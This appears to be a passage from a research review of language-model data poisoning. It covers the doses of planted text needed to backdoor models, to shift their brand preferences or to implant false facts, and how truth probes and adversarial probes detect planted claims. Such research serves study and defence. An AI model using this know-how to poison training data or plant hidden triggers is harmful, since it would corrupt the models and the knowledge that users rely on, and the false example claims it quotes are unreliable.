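This gives a reason to expect that a fixed number of planted passages will eventually stop working, because the passages move further apart as the corpus grows. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, the 250 documents were about 48 million tokens apart in the smallest model's corpus and about a billion apart in the largest model's. The backdoor worked in both models, so even the longer gap must have been short enough for the largest model.

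Model size may have helped. Chang and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the 1-billion-parameter one, but that a model gained no more from each exposure after training on 1.5 trillion tokens than after 170 billion. Souly and colleagues mostly increased model size and corpus size together, so the larger models' more efficient learning could have offset the longer gaps between exposures. When they kept model size fixed, the amount of clean text varied only fourfold.

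There was no true account of the Martian government to compete with the invented one. When a false claim is about a real subject, true statements in the text between planted passages can push the model back towards the right answer. In *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), four models fine-tuned on two conflicting versions of each fact gave both nearly equal probabilities, such as 43% and 41% for GPT-2 XL. When a fact had only one version, its probability was 60% to 66%. Krestnikov found that small models followed the majority when every false solution obeyed the same rule.

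### Does a constant count work without a trigger?

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this in pretraining, with an experiment on brand preferences. The researchers planted short conversations that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, with planted shares of 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped. Models trained without the planted conversations did so 52% to 55% of the time.

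Graf and colleagues report their results by share. Multiplying each share by the size of the corpus gives the dose, and the table below puts a selection of the results in that order:

| Planted tokens | Parameters | Corpus share | Increase over clean model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 |
| 104,000 | 260 million | 0.001% | 6.5 |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 |
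| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 |
| 600,000 | 150 million | 0.01% | 16.0 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 |
| 52 million | 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 19.0 |

The effect depends much more on the number of planted tokens than on their share of the corpus. At a fixed share of 0.001%, the effect rises from 3.0 to 11.2 points as the corpus and the model grow. But 260,000 planted tokens in a small corpus have nearly the same effect as 284,000 in one eleven times larger. Above about 2.6 million planted tokens, the effect levels off near 20 points. Each figure averages only 60 test comparisons, so differences of a few points mean little, but the overall trend is clear.

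A constant dose can therefore shift a model's preferences without a trigger, at least over this range. It is less clear whether the same holds for facts. Whether pilots prefer Boeing is a matter of opinion that ordinary text seldom settles, so the planted conversations had little competition. The larger models may also have learned more from each exposure, as in the experiments by Chang and colleagues. A decisive test would plant a fixed number of false passages about facts that also appear in a known number of true passages, and enlarge the corpus without changing the model.

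Fine-tuning on clean conversations removed most of the shift in the larger models. At a share of 0.1%, the 65-million-parameter model kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points, while the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept 2.6 of 19.0. Zhang and colleagues, however, found a persistent effect at the same share. A smaller amount of planted text can't explain the difference, because Graf and colleagues used all of theirs on a single pair of companies. The two groups also used different post-training data, which may matter more.

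Even with a trigger, a constant number of poisoned examples seems to work only above some minimum. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), fine-tuning taught Qwen3-8B to answer a user named Michael in German. With 100,000 clean examples, 500 poisoned examples were enough but 400 were not. In another test in the paper, adding clean examples weakened the effect of 500 poisoned ones. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the highest rate of the planted behaviour in each run stayed between 42% and 62%, even with 400,000 clean examples.

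Damage to a model's general quality follows a different pattern. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, mixed corrupted text into pretraining corpora and measured the models' perplexity on clean text. The relative increase over a matched clean model was approximately

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

where ε is the poisoned share of the tokens, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. They prove that a would normally be 2 if the training loss changed smoothly with the share, so that halving the share would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers and varied with the size of the model and the length of training. Halder and colleagues suggest that this happens because rare examples carry much of the useful information in text. Their measure averages over all clean text, so it would barely register a model that had learned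 one false fact.

Researchers have varied the number of false passages about real facts more directly in already pretrained models. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), models typically learned a false fact after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and less plausible facts required more. In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on 1,000 short statements per fact, after which the models preferred the wrong capital city in at least 95.8% of direct tests.

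## Continued training on false statements about known facts

Developers often train a finished model further on new text to update its knowledge or teach it a specialist subject. This continued pretraining uses the same next-token loss as the original training, but it starts with a model that already gives correct answers about many of the facts the new text may contradict. Researchers can therefore pick some of these facts, train the model on chosen numbers of true and false statements about them, and track how its answers change.

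### Fifty-two facts and no other text

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued the training of four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on passages about 52 well-known facts. Each passage gave either the true answer or a plausible false one, in the style of an encyclopedia, news report, forum, social media post or academic paper. All the false passages about a fact gave the same wrong answer, such as the tiger instead of the cheetah as the fastest animal, Marseille as the capital of France, or 78 instead of 79 as gold's atomic number.

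Each run lasted about 12,000 steps with four passages per step, which comes to roughly 900 passages per fact:

| False share of passages | False passages per fact | True passages per fact | False answers, all models | Average preference for the true answer, 3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 800 | 5–9% | +3 to +4 |
| 50% | 450 | 450 | 27–33% | −1.5 |
| 90% | 800 | 90 | above 55% | −4.5 |
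| 100% | 900 | 0 | above 55% | −7.3 |

The last column is the model's final score for the first token of the true answer minus its final score for the first token of the false one, so a negative number means the model favoured the falsehood. The rate of false answers peaked at about 64%, in the largest model. It stayed well below 100% mainly because a quarter to a third of the answers typically matched neither alternative.

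According to the abstract of *Layer of Truth*, a false share of 50–100% flips over 55% of responses. The results in the body of the paper support that figure only for shares of 90% and 100%. The abstract of an earlier version reported flips after "minimal poisoned exposure", which is hard to reconcile with a flip rate of 5–9% at a false share of 10%.

At a false share of 10%, the 3-billion-parameter model was wrong in about 11% of the answers that matched one of the two alternatives. Frequency matching predicts almost exactly this rate if the software samples its answers. With greedy decoding, a frequency-matching model would hardly ever be wrong at that share, so the errors would have to come from differences between facts. After training on an equal mix, a model can also still produce both answers. *Where Knowledge Collides* asked fine-tuned models the same question in several wordings,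 and GPT-2 XL gave both conflicting answers for 48% of the facts, while three other models did so for more than 65%.

### What the missing text changes

Every passage in this corpus concerns one of the 52 facts, so the corpus false share equals the local false share. In a real update, the two would differ greatly. The corpus has at most 12 million tokens. If a developer mixed the half-false version into 10 billion tokens of unrelated text, the corpus false share would fall from 50% to about 0.06% of tokens, but the local false share for each fact would still be 50%.

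Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026), in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, provide evidence that the local share of false statements matters more than the overall share. They trained small models on a stream of short claims, including lies about facts the models already knew. Each lie appeared twice in the stream, and the training procedure could replay it later. The stream never stated the truth about these facts, so the local false share for each was 100%. When the procedure selected the claims most surprising to the model, the model adopted 99–100% of the lies, whatever their share of the stream. When it selected claims at random and lies made up 30% of the stream, the model adopted 89% of them.

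Unrelated text may still have some effect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), one of the few sources to vary it, found that mixing in ordinary pretraining text weakened the bias towards planted content in a model's activations.

The ratio also leaves out everything the model had read before. Its original corpus must have contained far more than 900 passages that name Paris as the capital of France. Yet Churina and colleagues found larger shifts on common, concrete facts than on specialized ones. The most recent text evidently counts for much more than its share of everything the model has read. If every passage counted equally, the new ones would barely matter, and the most famous facts would be the hardest to change.

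The experiment can't separate the effect of the number of false passages from the effect of their ratio to true ones, because adding false passages always meant removing true ones. Ninety false passages about a fact might have had a much larger effect without the 800 true ones. The findings are also limited because all four models belong to one family. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) found that how readily models take up new knowledge depends on how far their original training went past the compute-optimal point, the amount of training that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. According to the paper, results from a single family may not generalize.

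### Sudden flips and late layers

A model tended to favour the true answer over many checkpoints and then switch to the false one within a short stretch of training. When all the passages were false, a visible shift came after about 1,000 steps, or roughly 77 passages per fact. Some answers switched much sooner. After 100 steps, the 7-billion-parameter model answered that 5 × 6 is 25 and described this as the result of adding 5 to itself six times.

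Churina and colleagues interpret the jumps as a threshold beyond which a dormant false association takes over. A simpler explanation is that they recorded only which of two answers was more probable, a result that must switch all at once even if the probabilities change steadily. The 3-billion-parameter model's underlying scores changed quickly at first and then slowed. With entirely false passages, its average preference for the truth fell from +0.5 at step 100 to −4.8 at step 1,161, and then only to −7.3 over the next 10,000 steps.

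The researchers used a logit lens to find where in the network the false answer overtook the true one. This method converts an intermediate layer's activations into next-token scores as if that layer were the last. In the 36-layer model, the preference for false answers appeared mainly in layers 25 to 36. For the fastest animal, the cheetah scored higher than the tiger until about layer 28, and the tiger scored much higher by the end. But when only 10% of the passages were false, the preference for true answers was also strong in the last few layers, so these may just be the layers where this method can detect any answer.

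Churina and colleagues also tried to reverse the change by activation patching. They copied the activation at the last token of a question from a clean checkpoint into the corrupted model, one layer at a time. This restored the preference for the true answer in up to 56.8% of cases, and patching late layers worked best. But a late activation at that position already contains most of the information that determines the clean model's answer, so the recovery is weak evidence that the corrupted model still stores the truth.

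The paper concludes that patching had less effect where the preference for the falsehood was stronger. But it reports a correlation of −0.74 between the preference for the true answer and the gain from patching, which means the gain tended to be larger in those cases.

### Damage from narrow training

The models also got worse at HellaSwag, a test of picking the most sensible continuation of a short description. The 3-billion-parameter model's score fell from 53% to between 37% and 41%, averaged over the checkpoints in each condition. In the control condition, the same model trained for as long on true passages and lost 15 to 17 points by its later checkpoints. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from training on a small, repetitive corpus, although Churina and colleagues attribute it to the false content.

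That would also explain why the models' language broke down. When Churina and colleagues asked for explanations of the false answers, early checkpoints responded fluently, while later ones repeated themselves or drifted into the style of a travel forum. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) describes similar declines without any planted falsehoods. A small Llama model's factual recall peaked after three to five passes in a long training run on a narrow set of documents, then collapsed, and its accuracy on other tasks also fell.

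### A dose that competes with true statements

Tian and Rizoiu controlled for this kind of damage by training two copies of each model. One copy trained on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and the other trained on the same number of statements in the same positions, but with the true capital.

In the runs with the two smallest models, which have 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, 465 true statements about each country stayed in the corpus. This makes it possible to calculate the local false share:

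| False statements per fact | Local false share | False share of the corpus (tokens) | Direct tests that favoured the false capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 52% | 21% | 54.5% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 35% | 100% |

The models began to favour the false capitals at about the point where these became the majority answer in the new corpus, even though the original training had overwhelmingly favoured the true ones. Krestnikov's small models, trained from scratch, also switched at about the point where the falsehood became the majority answer in their training data.

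Fewer false statements can be enough when nothing in the new corpus contradicts them. In separate runs, Tian and Rizoiu trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma on 128 false statements for each of 12 countries, along with background text that never mentioned those countries. Both models then favoured all 12 false capitals. These models differ from the smaller ones in more than size, so the comparison is only suggestive.

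Training on fewer false statements can make a false answer more probable without changing what the model writes. In another run, about 90 false statements per country raised the probability of the false answer's first token from 0.7% to 12.8% in the smaller Qwen model and from 0.005% to 13.5% in the larger one. Neither model wrote a false capital in response to any of 55 prompts.

How the false documents are written also affects how many are needed to implant a false fact. *Believe It or Not* found that documents worked better when they were consistent with one another and stated the claim directly. How realistic or credible the text looked mattered much less.

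### From a stated fact to a decision

Tian and Rizoiu tested whether a model that gives a false answer also acts on it. They built a guessing game with eight city cards, including the true capital and the false one. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four listed cities. A fixed rule then picks the card that best fits the answers. Any two cards differ on four of the seven questions, so a single wrong answer cannot change the result. The training text never mentioned the game.

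These are the results after training on 1,000 statements per fact, with each figure averaged over five runs:

| Model | False capital favoured in direct tests | False card chosen: truthful → false training | True card chosen: truthful → false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
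| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

The models almost always favoured the false capital in direct tests, but training on false statements raised the share of games won by the false card by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The game's tolerance for errors explains part of this gap. Even on single questions that distinguished between the two capitals, however, the smallest model favoured the false one only 42% of the time, compared with 27–29% after truthful training.

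The model may have learned to give the false capital mainly when the wording resembled the training statements. Those statements all followed five templates, and a question about a group of four cities looks quite different. Metales and Grabenheinrich found a similar limit. Their surprise-driven model repeated 98% of the lies about known facts in response to the original prompts, but none of their systems repeated more than 37% of such lies when the researchers reworded the questions.

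Asking a model for an intermediate step can make it use the false fact. One of the 1.5-billion-parameter models correctly gave Chile's currency as the Chilean peso. When the prompt told it to name the capital first, it answered "Berlin" and then gave the currency as the euro. Across 231 questions of this type, three such models gave an answer that fitted the false capital 63 times when they had to name the capital first, and once when they did not. Only four examples, all from one model, passed strict checks, so it is unclear how often this happens elsewhere.

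Training on false statements also led to wrong choices other than the planted answer. Gemma's accuracy in the game fell by 26.4 points, but the false card was selected only 10.3 points more often, so most of the additional errors were other cities. If some of a model's answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one, a third card can be the best match. An audit that counts only the planted answer would miss these errors.

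False statements can also affect a model's decisions about facts it still gets right when asked directly. After 500 false statements per fact, the smallest model still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but those 15 accounted for 26 of the 63 games that changed from the true card to the false one. This happened because the model barely preferred the true capital even in those cases. Its average preference, measured as a difference in log probability per token, had fallen from 18.4 to 0.15. In the other 18 cases, it had fallen by a similar amount, from 16.4 to −0.30.

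### General exams miss the change

Tian and Rizoiu checked for wider damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. The original Qwen3.5-9B scored 77.4%. It scored 73.3% after training on the true capital of Spain and 73.0% after training on the claim that the capital is Beijing. The falsehood accounted for 0.3 of the 4.4 points lost, well within the margin of error. The same comparison for the location of the spleen gave a difference of 0.2 points.

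These small differences varied with the prompt and the random seed. When the prompt included five worked examples, the model trained on the false capital scored 1.2 points below the truthful model, a gap too large to attribute to the choice of questions. In a repeat with another random seed, the truthful model did unusually badly and scored 10 points below the one trained on the false capital.

The exam was also a poor test of what the model had learned. Only two of its questions were about the spleen's location. The model trained on the false location answered both correctly, although it favoured the false location in all 12 targeted tests. Peng, Wu and Chen (2025) also report in *Swallowing the Poison Pills* that false training can change specific facts while leaving a model's general usefulness intact.

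### Retraining on the truth

More training on unrelated text did not remove the false capitals. In one experiment, the number of prompts that produced them rose from 121 to 146 out of 165 after further training on text that did not mention the affected countries. Training on true statements worked much better, at least in direct tests.

Accuracy in the game depended on how Tian and Rizoiu had introduced the falsehoods. In one set of runs, false statements had replaced all the true ones in the corpus. After retraining on the truth, these models favoured the true capital in 96.4–100% of direct tests, but their accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models that had not been trained on the false statements reached 88.4% in the game after the same retraining.

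The corrected models chose the false card on only 25 of 825 boards, so the false capitals had not survived in a hidden form that controlled the models' choices in the game. The models answered "true" to about half the questions, whether or not that was correct, and did badly even when the true and false capitals were in the same group. They had been much better at the game before the correction, with an accuracy of 81–94%, so the correction appears to have disrupted their ability to answer this type of question.

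The result was milder when the false statements had been added alongside the true ones. Correction restored the preference for the true capital to 98.8%, and accuracy in the game fell from 88.8% to 82.7%. Corrected models with and without the false training did about equally well, with differences in both directions. But the preference for the truth was weaker in the models that had trained on falsehoods, with a median margin of 4.5 to 5.1, compared with 12.9 to 16.8 in the others.

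The near-total collapse occurred in three runs of one small model. Llama and Gemma also lost much of their ability to make such decisions after correction, but so did the copies that had never trained on falsehoods, so it is unclear how often truthful retraining does this damage or whether a gentler procedure would avoid it.

### A story that outlasted its number

Besides the false capitals, which were isolated claims that nobody believes, Tian and Rizoiu used real misinformation about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Facebook posts had claimed that police in New South Wales arrested more than 180 people for arson. According to the police, 183 people had faced legal action over bushfire offences, and 24 of them had been charged with deliberately lighting fires.

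They continued training a Qwen model on data that included 100 passages based on these posts. The passages made up 1.76% of the 256,000 tokens the model had to predict. They trained one control group on corrected versions of the posts and another on neutral text, then asked each model for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, without mentioning the claim.

| Training text | Answers that asserted arson arrests |
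|---|---|
| False posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 |

Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the original figure of 183 arrests. Others repeated the story with 13 or 133 arrests, so a search for "183" would have missed more than half of the false answers. The number of false answers ranged from two to eight out of 12 across the three training runs.

Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the legal wording separately to find out which part of the posts produced the false story. When the passages described arson arrests, 58% of answers repeated the false story if the passages gave the correct number, 24, and 67% did if they gave 183. When the passages described charges, no answers repeated it with either number. A model can therefore learn a false account of an event from a corpus in which every figure is right.

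The models trained on false posts gave the incorrect figure "183" less often as training went on. When asked how many people had been charged, they gave it in 22 of 48 replies at an early checkpoint and in 3 of 48 at the end. But decisions based on their replies got worse. Tian and Rizoiu tested whether each reply was above 50 and whether it was above 100. The true figure is 24, so the correct result was "no" on both tests. The number of wrong results rose from 78 to 86 out of 96, because many models answered "133" by the end.

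Wrong results also rose among the models trained on neutral text, from 55 to 68, often with the same wrong number, so some of the error came from continued training itself. None of the final models gave the right figure, 24, not even those trained on the corrected posts. The models had about 1.5 billion parameters according to the paper's appendix, though its main text names a newer Qwen version. Larger models might retain the details better.

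### From finished models to training from scratch

The doses in these experiments don't translate directly to pretraining. A finished model has already learned what a capital is and how people write about France, so it only has to learn a new association. The experiments also present the false statements close together at the end of training, with no later training to correct them. In pretraining, the same statements would be spread across a huge corpus, and the model would have more time to forget each one before the next.

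A finished model starts with a strong preference for the truth, which new false statements have to overcome. A model trained from scratch has no such preference at first, so it might adopt a falsehood after fewer statements. But it might instead need more, because the statements are so far apart in its training data. Only an experiment that planted the same statements in both pretraining and continued training could show which effect is stronger.

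The local false share probably carries over to pretraining better than the dose does. Both the finished models and Krestnikov's began to favour a consistent falsehood at about the point it became the majority. But the share in a finished model's new corpus leaves out what the model learned in earlier training, and a model in its first training has no such earlier knowledge.

None of these experiments shows how much falsehood in a pretraining corpus would prevent a model from learning to tell true statements from false ones. The models had already acquired whatever ability they had from their original corpora, and the new training altered between one and a few dozen facts, or 200 in the stream of lies. A model can give the wrong capital for 11 countries and still tell true capitals from false ones for all the others. If the original corpus had given the wrong capital for half of all countries,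 that ability might never have formed.

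## What truth probes show after a model has learned a falsehood

After a model is retrained on a falsehood, its activations may represent the false claim much as they represent true statements, or they may no longer separate true statements from false ones on any subject. Researchers can't tell which has happened from the model's false answers alone, so they use truth probes. However, a probe's result depends on how they found the truth direction.

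### Truth directions from labeled statements

The simplest method starts with statements that a researcher has labeled true or false. Marks and Tegmark use the difference between the two groups' average activations as the truth direction:

θ = mean(true) − mean(false)

The probe computes a weighted total for each statement, using θ as the weights, and converts it to a score between 0 and 1. A score near 1 means the probe classifies the statement as true.

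Models seem to use this direction. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) reviews the evidence. Marks and Tegmark shifted activations along various candidate directions, and shifting them along this one most increased the probability that a model called a false statement true.

The direction also reflects any other average difference between the two sets of statements. Azaria and Mitchell trained a similar probe and found that its output also varied with sentence length and word frequency, although it still classified statements as true or false more accurately than the model's own predictions did.

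### Truth directions from consistency

Burns and colleagues (2022) proposed a method that needs no labels. A statement and its negation cannot both be true, and one of them must be, so their probabilities should add up to 1. The method uses pairs such as "Paris is the capital of France" (x⁺) and "Paris is not the capital of France" (x⁻). It trains a probe, p, to minimize the average over all pairs of

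[1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving every statement a probability of 0.5, so the second term penalizes pairs in which neither probability is close to zero.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
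| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The loss cannot show which side is true, just as agreement between sources cannot. When the two probabilities add up to 1, replacing each probability p with 1 − p leaves the loss unchanged, so a researcher has to label the two sides using a few statements they already know to be true or false.

### Other properties that fit the same rule

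Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proved that the ambiguity goes beyond the sign. For any probe this method finds, another probe that detects an arbitrary property has the same loss. For example, a probe that outputs 1 for whichever version of a statement most people believe and 0 for the other has a loss of 0, the lowest possible, because the two outputs add up to 1 and the smaller one is 0. In their experiments, probes trained without labels failed to recover a model's knowledge when truth was not the most prominent feature of the text.

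An arbitrary property need not lie along a single direction in a model's activations, so a linear probe might never find it. But some properties that could be mistaken for truth do lie along one. Zhu and colleagues (2024) wrote short stories in which a character may hold a mistaken belief, and linear probes could recover both what the character believed and what was true in the story.

Probes trained with labels can also fail. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) retrained the probes of Burns and colleagues and of Azaria and Mitchell, and found that the probes did not generalize to negated statements, even when the training data included negations.

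Uncertainty about whether a probe detects truth or popularity matters most when the corpus contains a lot of falsehood, because the two kinds of probe would give different results only on facts that most of the corpus gets wrong.

Wen and colleagues (2025) look for consistency in labels instead of activations. Their method, internal coherence maximization, searches for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another and that do not contradict each other. A coherent false story could satisfy both conditions, because its claims also support one another.

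### How the surrounding text changes a score

Schouten and colleagues tested whether a probe's score for a statement depends on the text before it, using two sizes of Llama 2 and two versions of OLMo. In one example, a premise describes four children playing in water, and the probe scores the statement that the children are wet. The researchers then negated the premise, replaced it with an unrelated one or with random characters, or removed it.

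The probes' scores generally responded to relevant premises, as they should, but they also often changed in response to text irrelevant to the statement. How the probes erred depended on the layer, the model and the kind of data.

If the model treats whatever the text asserts as true, a negated premise that calls the description of the children incorrect should lower the score for the claim that they are wet. If the model relies on its own assessment of the premise, the negation should not change the score. Schouten and colleagues measured departures from both patterns, and no probe that responds to the premise can fit both perfectly.

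Researchers have also shifted the activations of a premise along the truth direction. The results suggest that the premise's position along this direction affects the score of the statement that follows, so the direction seems to play a part in how the model draws inferences. Studies of false training should therefore keep the surrounding text the same before and after training, since a change of prompt can shift a score by itself.

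### A moved fact or a degraded direction

Training on a falsehood can move that one claim to the true side of a direction that still separates other statements. It can also weaken the direction, making true and false statements harder to tell apart even on subjects the false text never mentioned. A rotated direction is easy to mistake for a weakened one because the old probe does badly in both cases. After a rotation, however, a new probe fitted to the retrained model works as well as the old one did before.

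Three measurements can distinguish these cases:

| Change in the model | Old probe on the planted claim | Old probe on unrelated statements | New probe on unrelated statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact moved | Scores it as true | Separates true from false | Separates true from false |
| The direction rotated | Unreliable | Does worse | Separates true from false |
| The separation degraded | Unreliable | Does worse | Does worse |

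A high probe score for the planted claim is not enough to show that the model represents the claim as true, because a probe that scored every statement highly would give the same result.

### Planting one false claim at a time

*Believe It or Not* mainly tested whether training on a false claim makes a model represent it as true. The researchers used synthetic document finetuning, in which one language model writes thousands of documents that treat a false claim as true and another model trains on them. For each claim, they trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Half of the training documents therefore asserted a falsehood, and the local false share for the claim was close to 100%.

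They compared this with two other ways of planting a claim. One was to put it in a persuasive system prompt, which comes before the conversation. The other was AlphaEdit, which changes the model's weights directly to link a subject to a new fact.

The truth direction came from a probe fitted to the retrained model on 200 statements that assigned things to right or wrong categories, such as "company" or "plant". The probe then scored true and false answers to multiple-choice questions about the planted claim. A test counted as a success for the false claim only if the probe scored the false answer as true and the true answer as false.

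Document training and prompting both produced high reversal rates for most of the 24 claims. The main exceptions were the most blatant falsehoods. The probe also worked well on ordinary true and false statements from Marks and Tegmark's collection. The retrained model had therefore kept a usable truth direction, and many of the planted claims had moved from the false side of it to the true side.

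A high probe score does not guarantee that a model will keep a claim when challenged. Prompted models scored high even though a prompt changes none of a model's weights, and they often gave up the claim when a second model argued against it. The probe may have detected only that a statement was true according to the prompt, which would fit what Schouten and colleagues found about context. When the researchers told the models that they had just been trained on something false, scores for planted claims fell more in the prompted models than in those trained on documents.

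The document-trained models also defended most claims better in conversation. They usually maintained these claims through four rounds of debate, and longer reasoning made little difference. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model switched positions partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

Blatant falsehoods were less stable. One model had learned that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. It used the false law to solve physics problems, but called the law an error when researchers asked it to criticize a text containing it. The probability that the original model assigned to the false answer accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between claims on most measures.

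Warnings in the documents did little to stop models from believing false claims. In one test, every document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notice weakened belief only in the blatant claims, although the models could recognize the warning when asked about it. An auditor can't assume that a false passage is harmless because the text labels it as false. A fact-check may have a different effect because it argues against the claim throughout, whereas these documents supported it after the opening notice.

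### A probe trained to catch planted claims

Standard probes learn from ordinary statements, so they may miss a difference between planted falsehoods and genuine knowledge. *Believe It or Not* therefore trained an "adversarial" probe on examples that included planted claims labeled as false.

They planted 20 false and 20 true facts in one 8-billion-parameter Llama model and also used 20 facts they had not planted. They trained the probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. The planted truths made it harder for the probe to succeed just by recognizing topics from the synthetic documents.

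This table shows the results of both tests for claims planted through documents:

| Type of claim | Example | Standard probe | Adversarial probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blatantly false | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Scored as true less often | Detected as false |
| Subtly false | Roman concrete absorbs methane to repair itself | Mostly scored as true | Detected as false |
| False event before the model's knowledge cutoff | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 | Mostly scored as true | Missed 3 of 5 |
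| False event after the cutoff | An uprising against Assad failed in December 2024 | Mostly scored as true | Missed all |

The adversarial probe detected at least 12 of the 20 planted falsehoods. The model had never learned what really happened in the events after its cutoff, so the probe's failure on those events is not evidence that training overwrote any knowledge. The researchers had also chosen surprising events, such as the fall of Assad's regime, so the false versions were often more plausible even before training on them. The events before the cutoff are a better test because the original corpus contradicted the false versions, but there were only five.

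The probe's detection of a false claim also does not show that the model still disbelieved it. When the researchers left the planted truths out of the probe's training, the probe detected more of the false events from before the cutoff. It had apparently learned to respond to traces of synthetic training as well as to falsehood.

They also broke a similar probe down into simpler features. Some responded to false geography or conspiracy theories, others to hypothetical scenarios, and others to whether something was normal or unusual. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than web pages did, which may have given the probe a cue unrelated to truth.

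### Does the damage spread?

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested whether training on one falsehood weakens the separation between true and false statements about unrelated topics. The author trained Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters on synthetic documents about one of three falsehoods: incorrect instructions for baking cakes, the discovery of a dwarf planet in 2024, or mathematics whose results depend on location.

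For comparison, the author trained other copies of the larger model on flight-booking dialogues, conversations with a helpful assistant, or math problems. A mean-difference probe then scored 40 simple statements, such as "The Great Wall of China is in China" and "Shakespeare wrote The Hunger Games".

| Training text | True statements, 8B | False statements, 8B | Gap, 8B | Gap, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
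| None | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| False baking instructions | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| New dwarf planet | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Variable mathematics | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Flight-booking dialogues | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 | – |
| Assistant conversations | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.89 | – |
| Mathematical problems | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 | – |

All three falsehoods narrowed the gap, by an average of 0.15 in the larger model and 0.08 in the smaller one. Rotation of the probe directions does not explain the narrowing, because the gap stayed narrower when the author fitted new probes after training. The new directions were also similar to the old ones, with a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

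The post attributes the narrowing of the gap specifically to false facts, but ordinary mathematical problems narrowed it by 0.13, more than the false baking instructions did. The dwarf planet claim also fits this explanation poorly. It scored 0.85 in the larger model even before training, so the documents hardly contradicted what the model already represented as true, yet they narrowed the gap by 0.15.

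The amount of training may matter too. In the larger model, the gap narrowed by 0.10 after training on the false dataset of 40,000 documents, by 0.15 after the one with 60,000, and by 0.21 after the one with 80,000. But the smaller model does not show this pattern, and 80,000 examples of dialogue did no damage, so quantity alone does not explain the narrowing. Unfamiliar subject matter might contribute, as the author suggests for the mathematical problems.

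A narrower gap also does not mean that the probe made more mistakes. Average scores of 0.70 and 0.03 are still far apart, and a suitable cut-off could classify nearly every statement correctly. The post does not report accuracy for these 40 statements. The gap narrowed in the larger model because true statements scored lower, and in the smaller one because false statements scored higher, with little change in the other scores.

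The analysis also covered statements that would become more likely if the planted claim were true. For example, if astronomers had discovered a dwarf planet, schools might have updated their science curricula.

| Planted claim | Claim's score, 3B | Change for its consequences, 3B | Claim's score, 8B | Change for its consequences, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baking instructions | 0.27 → 0.80 | +0.27 | 0.09 → 0.47 | −0.02 |
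| Dwarf planet | 0.94 → 0.99 | +0.05 | 0.85 → 0.94 | −0.06 |
| Variable mathematics | 0.68 → 0.89 | +0.10 | 0.40 → 0.94 | +0.16 |

In the smaller model, the consequences of all three claims moved towards the true side, but so did some unrelated control statements that should not have moved. In the larger model, the controls mostly stayed where they were, and only the mathematical claim clearly affected its consequences.

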